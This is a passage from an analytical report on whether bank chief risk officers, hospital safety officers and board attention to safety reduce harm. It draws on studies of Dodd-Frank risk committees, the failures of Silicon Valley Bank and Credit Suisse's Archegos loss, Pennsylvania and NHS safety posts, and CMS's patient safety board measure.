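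The study's data did not show whether a chief risk officer (CRO) attended the meetings where managers approved large deals or received the papers beforehand, and the American rules guaranteed neither. A bank could therefore have complied fully without its CRO becoming any better able to stop a particular deal. The null result is evidence against relying on a title and a quarterly committee, but it does not test the effect of guaranteed attendance and information.

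Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect. After looking at their risks more closely, some banks may have decided to take fewer while others decided they could take more, leaving the average unchanged. They also suggest that banks may have created the posts without giving them any power, but wonder whether supervisors would have allowed this. They cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Banks did write about risk more, with the average number of times the word appeared in a bank's annual filing rising from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015.

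René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, and his co-authors also find that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they question whether lower risk is the right test. Drawing on interviews about what committees do, they argue that a committee can still be valuable to shareholders. Their argument makes sense for a bank, which earns money by taking risks and may want to take more once it understands them better. It is less reassuring to depositors and taxpayers, who bear some of the losses when a bank fails but do not share in its profits.

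### A study that found lower risk

Jiang and co-authors also used the Dodd-Frank mandate but concluded that risk committees did reduce bank risk. They found better loan quality and higher profits as well. Risk fell more where committees had more members, more independent members or more meetings.

The study used an instrumental variable based on the law, which is something that pushes banks to adopt a risk committee and affects their risk only through that committee. In its simplest form, the method divides the law's effect on risk by its effect on the share of banks with committees. Suppose risk fell by 2 points more at banks affected by the law than at other banks, and the share with committees rose by 40 percentage points more. The estimated effect of a committee would then be a fall of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points.

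This calculation includes the effects of the law's other rules on those banks in the committee's effect. If stress tests caused half of the 2-point fall, the true effect of a committee would be 2.5 points, not 5. The problem is most serious if the comparison banks were exempt from the other rules. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduced it by comparing banks that were all subject to the law, but this left them with very few banks to study.

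This difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. The null result is the more credible estimate of the committee requirement's own effect, because it depends less on assuming that Dodd-Frank's other rules had no effect. But it is imprecise, and Jiang's findings are a reason not to treat the question as settled. The results on meetings and independence also fit the earlier evidence from the crisis, but they may partly reflect which banks already took risk seriously, since banks chose how far to exceed the legal minimum.

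### The loosening of 2018

If the Dodd-Frank rules restrained risk-taking by banks, removing them should have increased it. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz studied the May 2018 law that relieved many large banks of stress tests, liquidity rules and other requirements. They compared 20 bank holding companies that gained this relief, which had assets of $50 billion to $250 billion, with 71 smaller ones, which had $10 billion to $50 billion.

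The study's main measure was growth in risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. After the law passed, these assets grew about 2 percentage points faster per quarter at the larger banks than at the smaller ones, a big change given the average growth rate of about 2.5% a quarter. Faster growth does not always mean more danger, but the larger banks' capital also fell relative to their risk-weighted assets, and their estimated distance from insolvency shrank.

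The increase was smaller at banks with better governance scores, which suggests that good internal governance can partly make up for weaker regulation. The scores covered subjects such as board structure, executive pay and shareholder rights, but did not specifically measure the risk officer's position.

The study provides almost no evidence about risk committees or CROs. Chronopoulos and colleagues list the CRO requirement among the rules that the 2018 law relaxed, but the larger banks still needed both a CRO and a risk committee. The banks that lost the committee requirement were in the comparison group, where risk grew more slowly. The most likely explanation for the results is that stress tests, capital planning and liquidity rules had been limiting risk at the larger banks.

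### Whether risk officers encouraged risk

Some researchers think appointing a CRO can make a bank take more risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed CROs went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that became notorious in the financial crisis.

Pernell and her colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the new officers wanted to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. A derivative that promises high profit for little measured risk does well by this standard even if the risk is measured wrongly. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs had "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by reducing banks' safety margins. An officer with this outlook might attend every meeting and read every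 paper but still support a dangerous deal.

Their other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterward. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell suggests that creating a senior risk post led other managers to think someone else was dealing with risk, so they became less careful.

This possibility matters for any safety reviewer because it could cancel the benefit of giving that person more access. In the earlier four-link model, the whole gain from guaranteed attendance and information would disappear if colleagues relaxed and the number of dangerous proposals rose by 17%.

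It is hard to know how often this happens. The banks in the study chose when to appoint a CRO, and a bank planning to expand its derivatives business has a good reason to hire one first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives operations tended to have stronger risk functions. The mandate gives a somewhat cleaner test. In the 2019 version of the Dodd-Frank study, derivatives use did not rise significantly at the banks that had to appoint a CRO, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence either way. The evidence for moral licensing also comes from patterns across banks, which cannot show what managers were thinking.

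### How risk managers gain influence

Statistical studies of CROs and committee meetings do not show why managers listen to one risk officer and ignore another. In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two banks based in Britain for five years, studying how they built personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted and adapted tools for analysing and communicating risk.

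Hall and colleagues call this second activity "toolmaking" and argue that it is central to how experts win senior managers' attention. Executives have limited time and many sources of information, so a risk manager who can turn specialist knowledge into a model or report they use has an advantage over one who can only offer an opinion. The study covered only two banks, too few to show how common toolmaking is or how much it reduces losses, but five years of observation can reveal things that annual filings leave out.

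An attendance right could help a risk officer build personal connections, since regular meetings offer a chance to earn decision-makers' trust. It does less for toolmaking, which requires data, staff and time before the meeting. Lehman's CRO had a seat on its management risk committee, but the finance department calculated the firm's main risk limit. A useful information right would therefore include access to the underlying data, so that the officer can produce an independent analysis.

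Risk officers also want different kinds of influence. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes, who co-wrote the British study, found that some banks' risk teams wanted to give expert advice on major decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged its own performance. A seat at the meeting matters most to officers who work by giving advice. Those who work through performance measures can affect a deal before anyone proposes it, because managers know that a risky deal will count against their results.

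## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: two failures after the reforms

Inquiries into two large losses give details that the statistical studies lack, including what risk officers did at particular meetings and what happened while a bank had no chief risk officer. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no chief risk officer for most of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Credit Suisse had risk officers when the default of a client, Archegos Capital Management, cost it about $5.5 billion in March 2021.

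Neither inquiry was fully independent. The Federal Reserve reviewed the failure of a bank it had supervised, and Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the report on their own bank. Both reports still harshly criticize the institutions behind them, and both rely heavily on internal records.

### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology and life science companies and the venture capital funds that backed them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those clients deposited the money they had raised, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. SVB put much of this money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

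More rules applied to Silicon Valley Bank as it grew, but many came with long delays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, risk management was the only enhanced Dodd-Frank standard that still started at $50 billion in assets after the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve gives the dates for most of the other standards.

| Requirement | When it applied to SVB |
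|---|---|
| Risk committee and CRO | From $50 billion in assets, which SVB reached around the start of 2018 |
| Supervision as a large bank | February 2021, though the new team took over only that summer |
| Annual capital plan | January 2022 |
| Liquidity stress tests run by the bank, with a matching buffer of liquid assets | July 2022 |
| Reduced version of the standard liquidity ratio | Due in late 2023 |
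| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | Due in 2024 |

The bank therefore needed a CRO throughout 2022. Laura Izurieta held the post until 29 April, when she moved to a non-executive role to help with the transition, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). She left the company in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December and worked from New York, far from most of the bank's other leaders, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). SVB disclosed the dates of the gap in a filing on 3 March 2023, one week before it failed.

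Izurieta's departure had a different cause from Antoncic's at Lehman. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience to be CRO of such a large institution, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). The chief executive told supervisors in February 2022 that he intended to replace her. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the risk function, but many were new and were still making their first assessments of the bank in August.

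The directors tried to compensate by meeting more often. According to Keith Meyer's article on the collapse, the board's risk committee more than doubled its meetings during this period, to 18. Meyer argues that directors cannot stand in for a key executive. Aebi and colleagues had found that banks whose risk committees met more often had better returns before 2009, but SVB failed despite its extra meetings.

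### What the risk committee knew

SVB measured how a change in interest rates would affect its interest income over the next year and its economic value of equity, which is the value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. The second measure showed the danger in long-dated bonds much more clearly, and SVB had breached its limits on that measure on and off since 2017.

The risk committee heard about these breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The board's risk appetite statement covered only the income measure, and tested it only against a gradual fall in rates. Under SVB's *Risk Committee Charter* (2022), the committee was also supposed to review changes in the bank's risk profile, so it had grounds to escalate the breaches even though the statement left them out.

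Management responded in April 2022 by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay at the bank for longer, which made the mismatch between deposits and bonds look smaller without removing any risk. It also sold all its hedges against rising rates between March and July. The bank's financial risk group tended to collaborate with the business instead of challenging it.

Supervisors had seen the limit breaches in three successive annual examinations. In 2020 an examiner proposed advising SVB about its failure to escalate and correct them, but supervisors did not make this a formal finding. In May 2022 they issued three urgent findings, on the board, the risk management programme and internal audit. The examination covered the quality of reporting to the board, according to the supervisory letter published by California DFPI (2022), the state's bank regulator.

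Supervisors could also have cited SVB's lack of a chief risk officer as a violation of Regulation YY. After consulting staff in Washington, they decided against it because the bank was actively looking for a qualified replacement. A citation alone might not have changed much, since SVB already had a long list of unresolved findings, with 31 open when it failed. An enforcement action could have done more, for example by limiting the bank's risk-taking or requiring extra reports to the board. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing one, but the bank failed before they delivered it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

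### How much the vacancy mattered

SVB had taken most of its interest-rate risk before Izurieta stepped down. The bonds it planned to hold until they matured grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). At the end of 2022 these bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. On $98 billion, that is about $6 billion, or nearly two-fifths of the bank's $15.5 billion in capital. Selling some of the bonds would generally have forced SVB to recognise the losses on all of them.

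A new CRO in May 2022 would therefore have inherited a position that was very hard to undo, but some important decisions were still to come. A capable officer could have opposed the last hedge sales in July, or pressed for more cash in August, when the bank's own liquidity stress tests showed a shortfall of about $18 billion. Instead, management changed the tests' assumptions in October, which reduced the calculated shortfall. The bank still had no CRO in November, when the board received its first substantial briefing on the deposit problem.

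The vacancy in the chief risk officer (CRO) post probably removed a chance to limit the damage, but it did not create the main danger. The limit breaches had lasted for years with a CRO in post, so filling the job would not have guaranteed action. The Office of Rep. Sean Casten (2025) says the Federal Reserve found the vacancy to be a key factor in the failure, but the vacancy is not among the four key factors in the Federal Reserve's summary, which include the board's poor management of risk and the looser rules after 2018. In its governance chapter, the Federal Reserve says only that an empty CRO post removes "one layer of important internal oversight."

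The looser rules may have mattered more. Under the previous rules, SVB would have been about $8 billion short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, and it would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2020. An extra $8 billion could not have stopped the final run, when depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day. But earlier tests might have forced the bank to confront the problem while it still had time.

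### The bill to cap growth

Casten, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed penalizing banks that leave the post of chief risk officer (CRO) vacant. The Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act would require banks with at least $50 billion in assets to tell their regulators within 24 hours of losing a CRO, Banking Dive reported. They would have seven days to submit a hiring plan. Under the text introduced in Congress, a bank with no CRO after 60 days would have to announce the vacancy publicly, and its total assets could not rise above their level on the day the post became vacant until it hired someone.

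Casten introduced the bill in June 2023 with six Democratic cosponsors. It went to the House Financial Services Committee, and ProPublica's *H.R.4062* (2023) records no major action after that. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and U.S. Congress' *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* (2025) shows that it went to the same committee. In April 2026, congress.wiki's *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* (2025) still listed no progress after the day of introduction.

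The cap's one advantage over the existing rule is that it would take effect without a supervisor having to decide that a bank had searched for long enough. It would have started at SVB on 28 June 2022, but it probably would not have constrained the bank, because SVB had already stopped growing. Its assets fell from $217 billion at the end of March 2022 to about $209 billion at the end of the year. A limit on size also would not have prevented SVB from selling hedges or changing its models.

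The public notice might have had more effect. Investors could have pressed the bank to hire faster, but uninsured depositors might also have started to leave. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) questioned more broadly whether adding rules was useful, arguing that examiners needed to focus on the core financial risks that brought SVB down.

### How Credit Suisse handled Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps with Credit Suisse to bet on share prices, and put up collateral, called margin, to protect the bank if the bets went wrong. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on these swaps from 15–25% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller share of each position as the share price rose.

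Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) reconstructs what followed. The law firm Paul, Weiss based it on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records. Two groups watched the client's risk. One was a risk unit inside Prime Services, the business that dealt with hedge funds. The other was Credit Risk Management, which was independent of the business and set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted.

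Both groups knew about the breaches almost from the start. By April 2020, one measure of potential loss was more than ten times its $20 million limit. Staff discounted it because the bank had recently changed the calculation and they distrusted the results. On 22 July, a separate stress test put the exposure at $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. The business asked to replace the test's severe market crash with a milder "Bad Week", and the risk staff agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit.

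The Credit Risk Management analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the Prime Services risk unit was understaffed and "run by a salesperson learning the role." The unit's new head had previously handled Archegos in a sales and marketing job. The supervisor agreed that the unit was not managing the risk properly, but when they raised the matter with the unit again, it said it was making progress.

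Credit Risk Management then brought Archegos to a new Counterparty Oversight Committee, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another fund. The investment bank's CRO and chief operating officer co-chaired the committee, and the head of equities was a member. Credit risk staff and the head of the Prime Services risk unit presented the case at the committee's first meeting, in September 2020. The two heads of Prime Services were not members and were not invited.

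The committee asked Credit Risk Management to report any changes and return at a future meeting. It set no deadline for ending the breaches, and the lawyers found no evidence that anyone had called for urgent action. The committee did not take up Archegos again for nearly six months. During that time, Credit Risk Management lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised both of its limits, one with the approval of the investment bank's CRO. Lehman had also raised a limit that it was breaching.

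In February 2021 Credit Suisse's risk staff asked for another $1 billion in margin from Archegos. The business side refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million. Software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion in margin if its swaps were treated under the same rules as its ordinary share trading. They gave this figure to the head of the Prime Services risk unit, but the lawyers found no evidence that he passed it on to Credit Risk Management.

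The committee discussed Archegos again on 8 March, when its swap positions totalled $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. This time the committee set a timetable and put the head of the Prime Services risk unit in charge of it. Archegos was to move to a stricter margin system within a couple of weeks, and if it made no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million. Archegos ignored the proposal, and the bank paid it $2.4 billion of excess margin between 11 and 19 March.

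The investment bank's chief executive and the group's CRO both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before the default. Both were relying on memory and had reason to distance themselves from the decisions. David Mathers, the finance chief, sat on the group's main risk committee and ran the two British subsidiaries that held the trades. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, suggests that he might have raised the breaches with the committee if he had reviewed the exposure reports required by American swap rules, but says it is not known who was responsible for those reports.

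Staff failed to escalate because they feared losing a valuable client and were reassured by Archegos's record of meeting margin calls and the bank's right to demand more margin at any time, not because a rule or committee was missing. Breaches also had no automatic consequence. Each one led to another negotiation between the risk staff and the business, which often ended with a milder test or a higher limit. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay after the default.

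### Where the two chains broke

The four-link model from the start of the report shows how different the two cases were.

| Link | SVB in 2022 | Credit Suisse in 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No CRO from the end of April until December | Risk staff presented at both meetings, and a CRO co-chaired the committee |
| Knows | The risk committee knew of the breaches, but many of the stand-in risk officers were new | Risk staff knew of the breaches, but perhaps not of the $3 billion margin estimate |
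| Speaks | The risk group rarely challenged the business | Risk staff raised concerns within the investment bank, but apparently not with the group CRO |
| Decision-makers heed | Management changed its models | The business refused the $1 billion request, and the committee chose a much smaller fallback |

Because SVB had no CRO, its first link was close to zero for any decision that needed one, although the stand-in committee could still object. Filling the post would have fixed that link, but management would still have preferred to adjust its models. At Credit Suisse the first two links were strong. Giving the same risk staff more meetings or papers would have added little, because the business could reject their requests and the people who could overrule the business did not know there was a dispute.

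### What stronger rights might have changed

Neither inquiry tested what would have happened under different rights, so any answer is inference. At SVB, the most useful addition would probably have been a right to approve hedge sales and any model change that ended a limit breach. If the right had required the consent of a permanent CRO, the vacancy would have blocked the July hedge sales. That would have targeted the danger more precisely than a cap on growth. But Izurieta might still have approved the March and April changes, and SVB would still have had its long-dated bonds and nervous depositors, so it might have lost less money and still failed.

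A right of escalation looks more promising at Credit Suisse, especially an automatic one. If any breach lasting 30 days had to go to the group CRO and the board, the July 2020 breach would have reached them in late August, when Archegos's swaps with the bank were worth about $7 billion rather than the $20 billion they later reached. The directors had demanded prompt action after the earlier $214 million loss, so they might well have insisted on more margin. An extra $3 billion in margin could have cut the eventual loss to around $2.5 billion, if Archegos had paid it. If Archegos had taken its business elsewhere, the bank might have lost even less.

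The effect of an approval right is harder to judge because the risk staff already had a limited one. From about February 2021, the bank could not pay money to Archegos unless both the business and the risk function consented. Credit Risk Management approved all $2.4 billion of the March payments. Refusing might have been legally difficult because the money was margin above what the bank required, but the bank also had a contractual right to raise the requirement. An approval right would have made a difference only if it had covered the margin terms and the risk staff had been willing to lose the client.

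## Hospital safety officers and infection control directors

Hospitals harm patients far more often than banks fail, so the effect of a safety officer should be easier to measure in a hospital. McGaffigan and Cohen (2025) report in *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) Patient Safety Structural Measure* that almost 24% of hospital admissions involve at least one adverse event, an injury caused by the care itself. But lawmakers and health officials have usually required every hospital to create safety posts at the same time, alongside other reforms, so researchers lack a good comparison group.

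### Pennsylvania's patient safety officers

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002) requires every hospital in the state to have a patient safety officer and a patient safety committee. The officer must make sure that someone investigates every report of a "serious event", in which care led to a death or an unexpected injury, and every report of an "incident", in which care could have injured a patient but did not. If an investigation shows that patients are in danger, the officer must take whatever action is immediately necessary.

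That duty to act is stronger than anything the American or European bank rules require for a chief risk officer. But it begins only after staff have reported something, and the Act gives the officer no part in decisions such as whether to cut nursing posts or offer a new kind of surgery.

The officer sits on the safety committee with at least three of the hospital's health workers and two local residents who have no ties to the hospital. The committee meets at least monthly and may include no more than one trustee. Every quarter it must tell the hospital's chief administrator and governing body how many serious events and incidents occurred and what it recommends.

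Under the Act, the committee reports to the governing body, and an officer who disagrees with the rest of the committee has no separate right to address the trustees. The Act protects staff who report an event from retaliation, but it sets no rules for the officer's appointment, pay or dismissal.

The Act's provisions on information are stronger. Staff must report an event within 24 hours of finding it. The hospital must report a serious event to the state within 24 hours of confirming it and notify the patient in writing within seven days. A worker who has already reported a serious event internally can also report it anonymously to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency. If the Authority thinks the hospital's investigation was inadequate, it must carry out its own. A nurse can therefore take a concern beyond the officer, the committee and the trustees.

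Hospitals also have a legal reason to keep the officer involved. The Act keeps the committee's documents out of lawsuits. Under a Pennsylvania court ruling, however, a hospital may lose this protection if neither the officer nor the committee started or ran the investigation, according to the law firm Eckert Seamans' *Superior Court Clarifies Required Processes and Procedures for Healthcare Institutions*. The risk of losing this protection may be a stronger reason to keep the officer informed than the Act's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to report.

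It is unknown whether all this has made patients safer. The Patient Safety Authority's *Annual report* counts 256,679 serious events and incidents reported by hospitals and other facilities in 2022, about 700 a day, but a hospital whose staff trust the system will file more reports even if its care is improving. There appears to be no study that isolates the effect of the officers. That effect is hard to isolate because the state had no comparable count of harm from before the Act, every hospital had to comply, and the same Act changed the rules on malpractice lawsuits, which could also have changed how doctors behave.

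### England's infection control directors

In December 2003 the British government told every National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England to appoint a director of infection prevention and control. The main concern was MRSA, a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and can be fatal if it enters the bloodstream.

A health minister told Parliament in January 2004 that the infection control director would report directly to the chief executive and the board "and not through any other officer" (Hansard, 2004). The director could also challenge poor hygiene and antibiotic prescribing by other clinicians. This gave the director a reporting line that Lehman's risk function lacked and some authority over daily work.

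However, the minister described the post as an extra responsibility for an existing senior health professional, and the government did not create a new full-time job. Years later, in *Getting the basics right* (British Journal of Nursing), a serving director considered it "fairly unique" to do the work full time as a specialist nurse and described the responsibility as sometimes overwhelming. A director with another demanding job has less time to find out what is happening on the wards, even if she has good access to the board.

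The post of infection control director began as government policy, became part of a legal code of practice under the Health Act 2006, and remains in the code's successors. *Quality improvement statement 1*, written for hospital boards by NICE, the national body for health guidance, adds that the director should be involved when a hospital negotiates its infection targets with the organisations that pay for its services. The director is therefore involved before a target is fixed, much earlier than a risk officer is under the typical bank rule.

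MRSA bloodstream infections then fell by about 80% in seven years. The figures below come from the Health Protection Agency's mandatory national count, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Year, April to March | MRSA bloodstream infections in England | Some of the measures introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 7,700 | Infection control directors announced |
| 2004–05 | 7,200 | Target to halve infections by 2008; hand-washing campaign |
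| 2005–06 | 7,100 | National programme on safer clinical procedures |
| 2006–07 | 6,400 | Legal code of practice, with inspections; visits by government improvement teams |
| 2007–08 | 4,500 | "Deep clean" of every hospital |
| 2008–09 | 2,900 | More inspections |
| 2009–10 | 1,900 | MRSA screening for most planned admissions |
| 2010–11 | 1,500 | Screening extended to emergency admissions |

The timing makes it hard to credit the directors alone for the fall in infections. No NHS organisation had one in 2003, as Hansard (2004) also records, so 2004–05 was the first full year they could have had an effect. By 2005–06 infections had fallen only 8%. The steep drop came later, after the government had added legal duties, inspections and pressure on chief executives to meet the target. Directors might have needed a couple of years to become effective, but the figures fit at least as well with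 the idea that access to the board mattered little until boards had a strong reason to care about infections.

There are too many other programmes to separate. The Department of Health's *The Health and Social Care Act 2008* (2009), a new version of the code, refers readers to several earlier national initiatives on infection and cleaning and lists the criteria inspectors would use to judge hospitals.

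Sheldon Stone and colleagues (2012) tried to separate some of these effects in a four-year BMJ study of the hand-washing campaign in hospitals in England and Wales. The hospitals' purchases of soap and alcohol hand rub nearly tripled. After adjusting for these purchases and other factors, Stone and colleagues found that MRSA bloodstream infections were about 14% lower after the publication of the Health Act 2006, and about 9% lower for at least six months after a visit from a government improvement team.

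We can learn little about the infection control director from either result. The 2006 Act strengthened the post and the inspections at the same time, so its 14% includes the effects of both. Bloodstream infections with ordinary strains of the same bacterium also did not fall during the study, although better hygiene should reduce them too. This may be because the target covered only MRSA, so hospitals concentrated on it, or because the dominant MRSA strains were already dying out. David Wyllie and colleagues (2011) found that the decline in MRSA in Oxfordshire hospitals was mostly in particular strains and began before the hospitals stepped up infection control.

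A director's access can have little effect when managers have other priorities. Stoke Mandeville Hospital, north-west of London, had two outbreaks of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, between 2003 and 2005, and at least 33 patients died. The Healthcare Commission, then the hospital inspectorate, reported in 2006 that senior managers had not followed their infection control team's advice to isolate patients, partly because they were focused on waiting-time targets and finances. The second outbreak began in autumn 2004, after the government had told every hospital to appoint a director. The managers knew about the danger, but they were also under pressure to meet a target that affected their own careers. A few years later, the MRSA target put similar pressure on managers to control infections.

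### Safety's share of board time

The United States has taken a different approach by asking hospitals how much of their boards' time goes to safety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance programme for older Americans, calls this the Patient Safety Structural Measure. Each hospital answers yes or no to 25 statements in five groups, known as domains. Two of the statements, on a form titled CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure*, deal directly with what the board hears:

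- Reporting on patient and workforce safety "accounts for at least 20% of the regular board agenda and discussion time".
- Senior executives and members of the governing board receive notice of any confirmed serious safety event within three business days.

A third statement, which is close to an attendance right for patients, is about whether the hospital has an advisory council of patients and families with "representation at board meetings". None of the 25 statements gives a particular safety officer the right to attend board meetings or speak to the board.

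For a board that meets six times a year for three hours, 20% comes to about three and a half hours a year. NRC Health's *Board Guidance on the New Patient Safety Structural Measures* (2025) says that only the full board's time counts, not discussion in a safety committee. Boards can, however, count time spent on safety within other subjects, such as the risks of a planned new service. This sensibly rewards boards for considering safety when they make decisions, but it also makes the percentage easy to inflate.

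The Quality Reporting Center's *PCHQR PSSM Attestation Guide* (2025) defines the regular agenda as the agenda of the board's routinely scheduled meetings, so special meetings don't count toward the 20% standard. A board could approve a merger at an urgent meeting without mentioning safety and still meet the standard.

The notice rule also has limits. A hospital need not tell the whole board if it tells the senior executives and the board members responsible for serious events, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026). It can give notice before it finishes its investigation. The three days start when the hospital confirms the event, so slow confirmation pushes back the deadline. Even so, Credit Suisse had no comparable rule for its Archegos limit breaches.

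Hospitals first answered in spring 2026, for calendar year 2025. They earn one point for each domain in which they answer yes to all five statements, for a maximum of five. A low score carries no penalty, but CMS cuts a quarter of the annual payment increase for hospitals that fail to report. In the agency's latest annual review, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) announced in July the removal of three other measures from the hospital reporting programme but kept this one.

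CMS planned to publish the first scores in October 2026, along with the number and percentage of hospitals at each score, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026). Because CMS publishes only the total, readers can be sure that a hospital said yes to the 20% statement on board time only if it scored all five points. A hospital that meets 20 of the 25 statements but misses one in each domain scores zero, even if its board spends half of every meeting on safety.

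KevinMD's *How hospitals can prepare for CMS's new patient safety rule* (2025) reports that many hospitals that tried the questions early gave themselves 0, 1 or 2 points. This is weak evidence because it comes from an opinion article. The article also describes the 20% requirement as fairly easy to meet. If so, low scores would mostly reflect trouble with other statements.

CMS publishes the score without requiring anyone outside the hospital to confirm its answers. Patients For Patient Safety US, an advocacy group that supports the measure, warns on its page *Guardians PSSM* that publication will pressure hospitals to "check the box" without making real changes. Jaklevic reported in *New ‘structural’ patient safety measure for hospitals* that the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main trade group, considered the measure insufficiently tested and preferred that hospitals be judged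 on what happens to patients. The association has an interest in lighter regulation, but it is right that nobody has shown that moving a board from 10% to 20% makes care safer.

### What research on hospital boards has found

Much of the case for giving safety more board time comes from surveys. In *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein (2010) surveyed 922 board chairs of American non-profit hospitals, and 722 replied. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities. A little under two-thirds of boards had quality on the agenda at every meeting, while nearly all discussed finances every time.

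Jha and Epstein compared the board chairs' survey answers with how reliably each hospital gave recommended treatments for conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia. Chairs of the best hospitals were more likely to say that quality was a priority and a regular subject at board meetings. Many boards had a poor idea of how their hospitals were doing. Among chairs of hospitals with the worst scores, 58% thought their hospital was better than the typical one, and none thought it was worse.

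A board that believes its hospital is above average has little reason to question a reassuring report, which is a serious problem for the attendance-and-information approach. Including outside comparisons in the board's papers probably helps. CMS also asks hospitals whether they track their safety figures against external benchmarks.

For *Hospital Board And Management Practices Are Strongly Related To Hospital Performance On Clinical Quality Metrics* (2015), Thomas Tsai, Ashish Jha, Atul Gawande and colleagues surveyed boards and interviewed front-line managers in American and English hospitals. The interviewers scored how well managers handled tasks such as setting targets and monitoring performance.

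Hospitals with better boards tended to have better management scores, and those with better management scores tended to give better care. Where the board paid more attention to clinical quality, managers were better at monitoring it. This suggests a plausible way for a board to affect patients indirectly: directors ask about infections, managers start to track them, and ward staff then notice when infection rates rise.

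Both studies measured associations, which could have several other explanations. A rich, well-run hospital can afford good managers and attract capable directors. Managers could also influence the board, since reliable data from them makes a useful discussion easier. And boards may talk more about their hospitals' results when those results are good. Jha and Epstein relied on chairs to describe their own boards, and the chairs' view of their hospitals' performance shows how inaccurate their answers can be.

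Research on clinicians who serve on boards bears a little more directly on who attends decisions. In *Clinicians on the Board* (2013), Gianluca Veronesi, Ian Kirkpatrick and Francesco Vallascas examined English NHS hospitals over three years and found that those with a larger share of clinicians on the board had better quality ratings from the regulator. The association was strongest for doctors and much weaker for nurses and other health professionals.

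Veronesi and colleagues still found the association after testing for the possibility that good hospitals find it easier to recruit doctors to their boards. This makes their result more convincing than a simple comparison, although no such test can rule out every hidden difference between hospitals. In a smaller study of non-profit hospitals in California, Ge Bai and Ranjani Krishnan (2015) also found that those with no doctor on the board scored a few percentage points lower on several measures of recommended care.

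These doctors were full board members who could vote as well as attend, and many were also executives with their own staff and budgets. If they did improve care, a non-voting safety officer who attends the same meetings might achieve less. It is also unclear why nurses, who may know more about daily conditions on the wards, had so little measurable effect. Perhaps other directors defer more to doctors. If so, a guaranteed seat helps someone more when they already have high status, and a mandate cannot easily give them that status.

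### What Mid Staffordshire's board did not learn

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, gave some patients appalling care between 2005 and 2009. Staff left patients without food, water or help getting to the toilet, and receptionists in the emergency department assessed how urgently people needed treatment. Robert Francis, a senior barrister, led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran the hospital. The second, a public inquiry that reported in February 2013, heard from more than 160 witnesses.

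The trust's board met regularly throughout, and its executive directors included a doctor and a nurse, as the law required of NHS trusts. Francis nevertheless mainly blamed the board, which he wrote "did not listen sufficiently to its patients and staff". The directors focused on balancing the budget, meeting national targets and becoming a foundation trust, a status that brought more financial independence.

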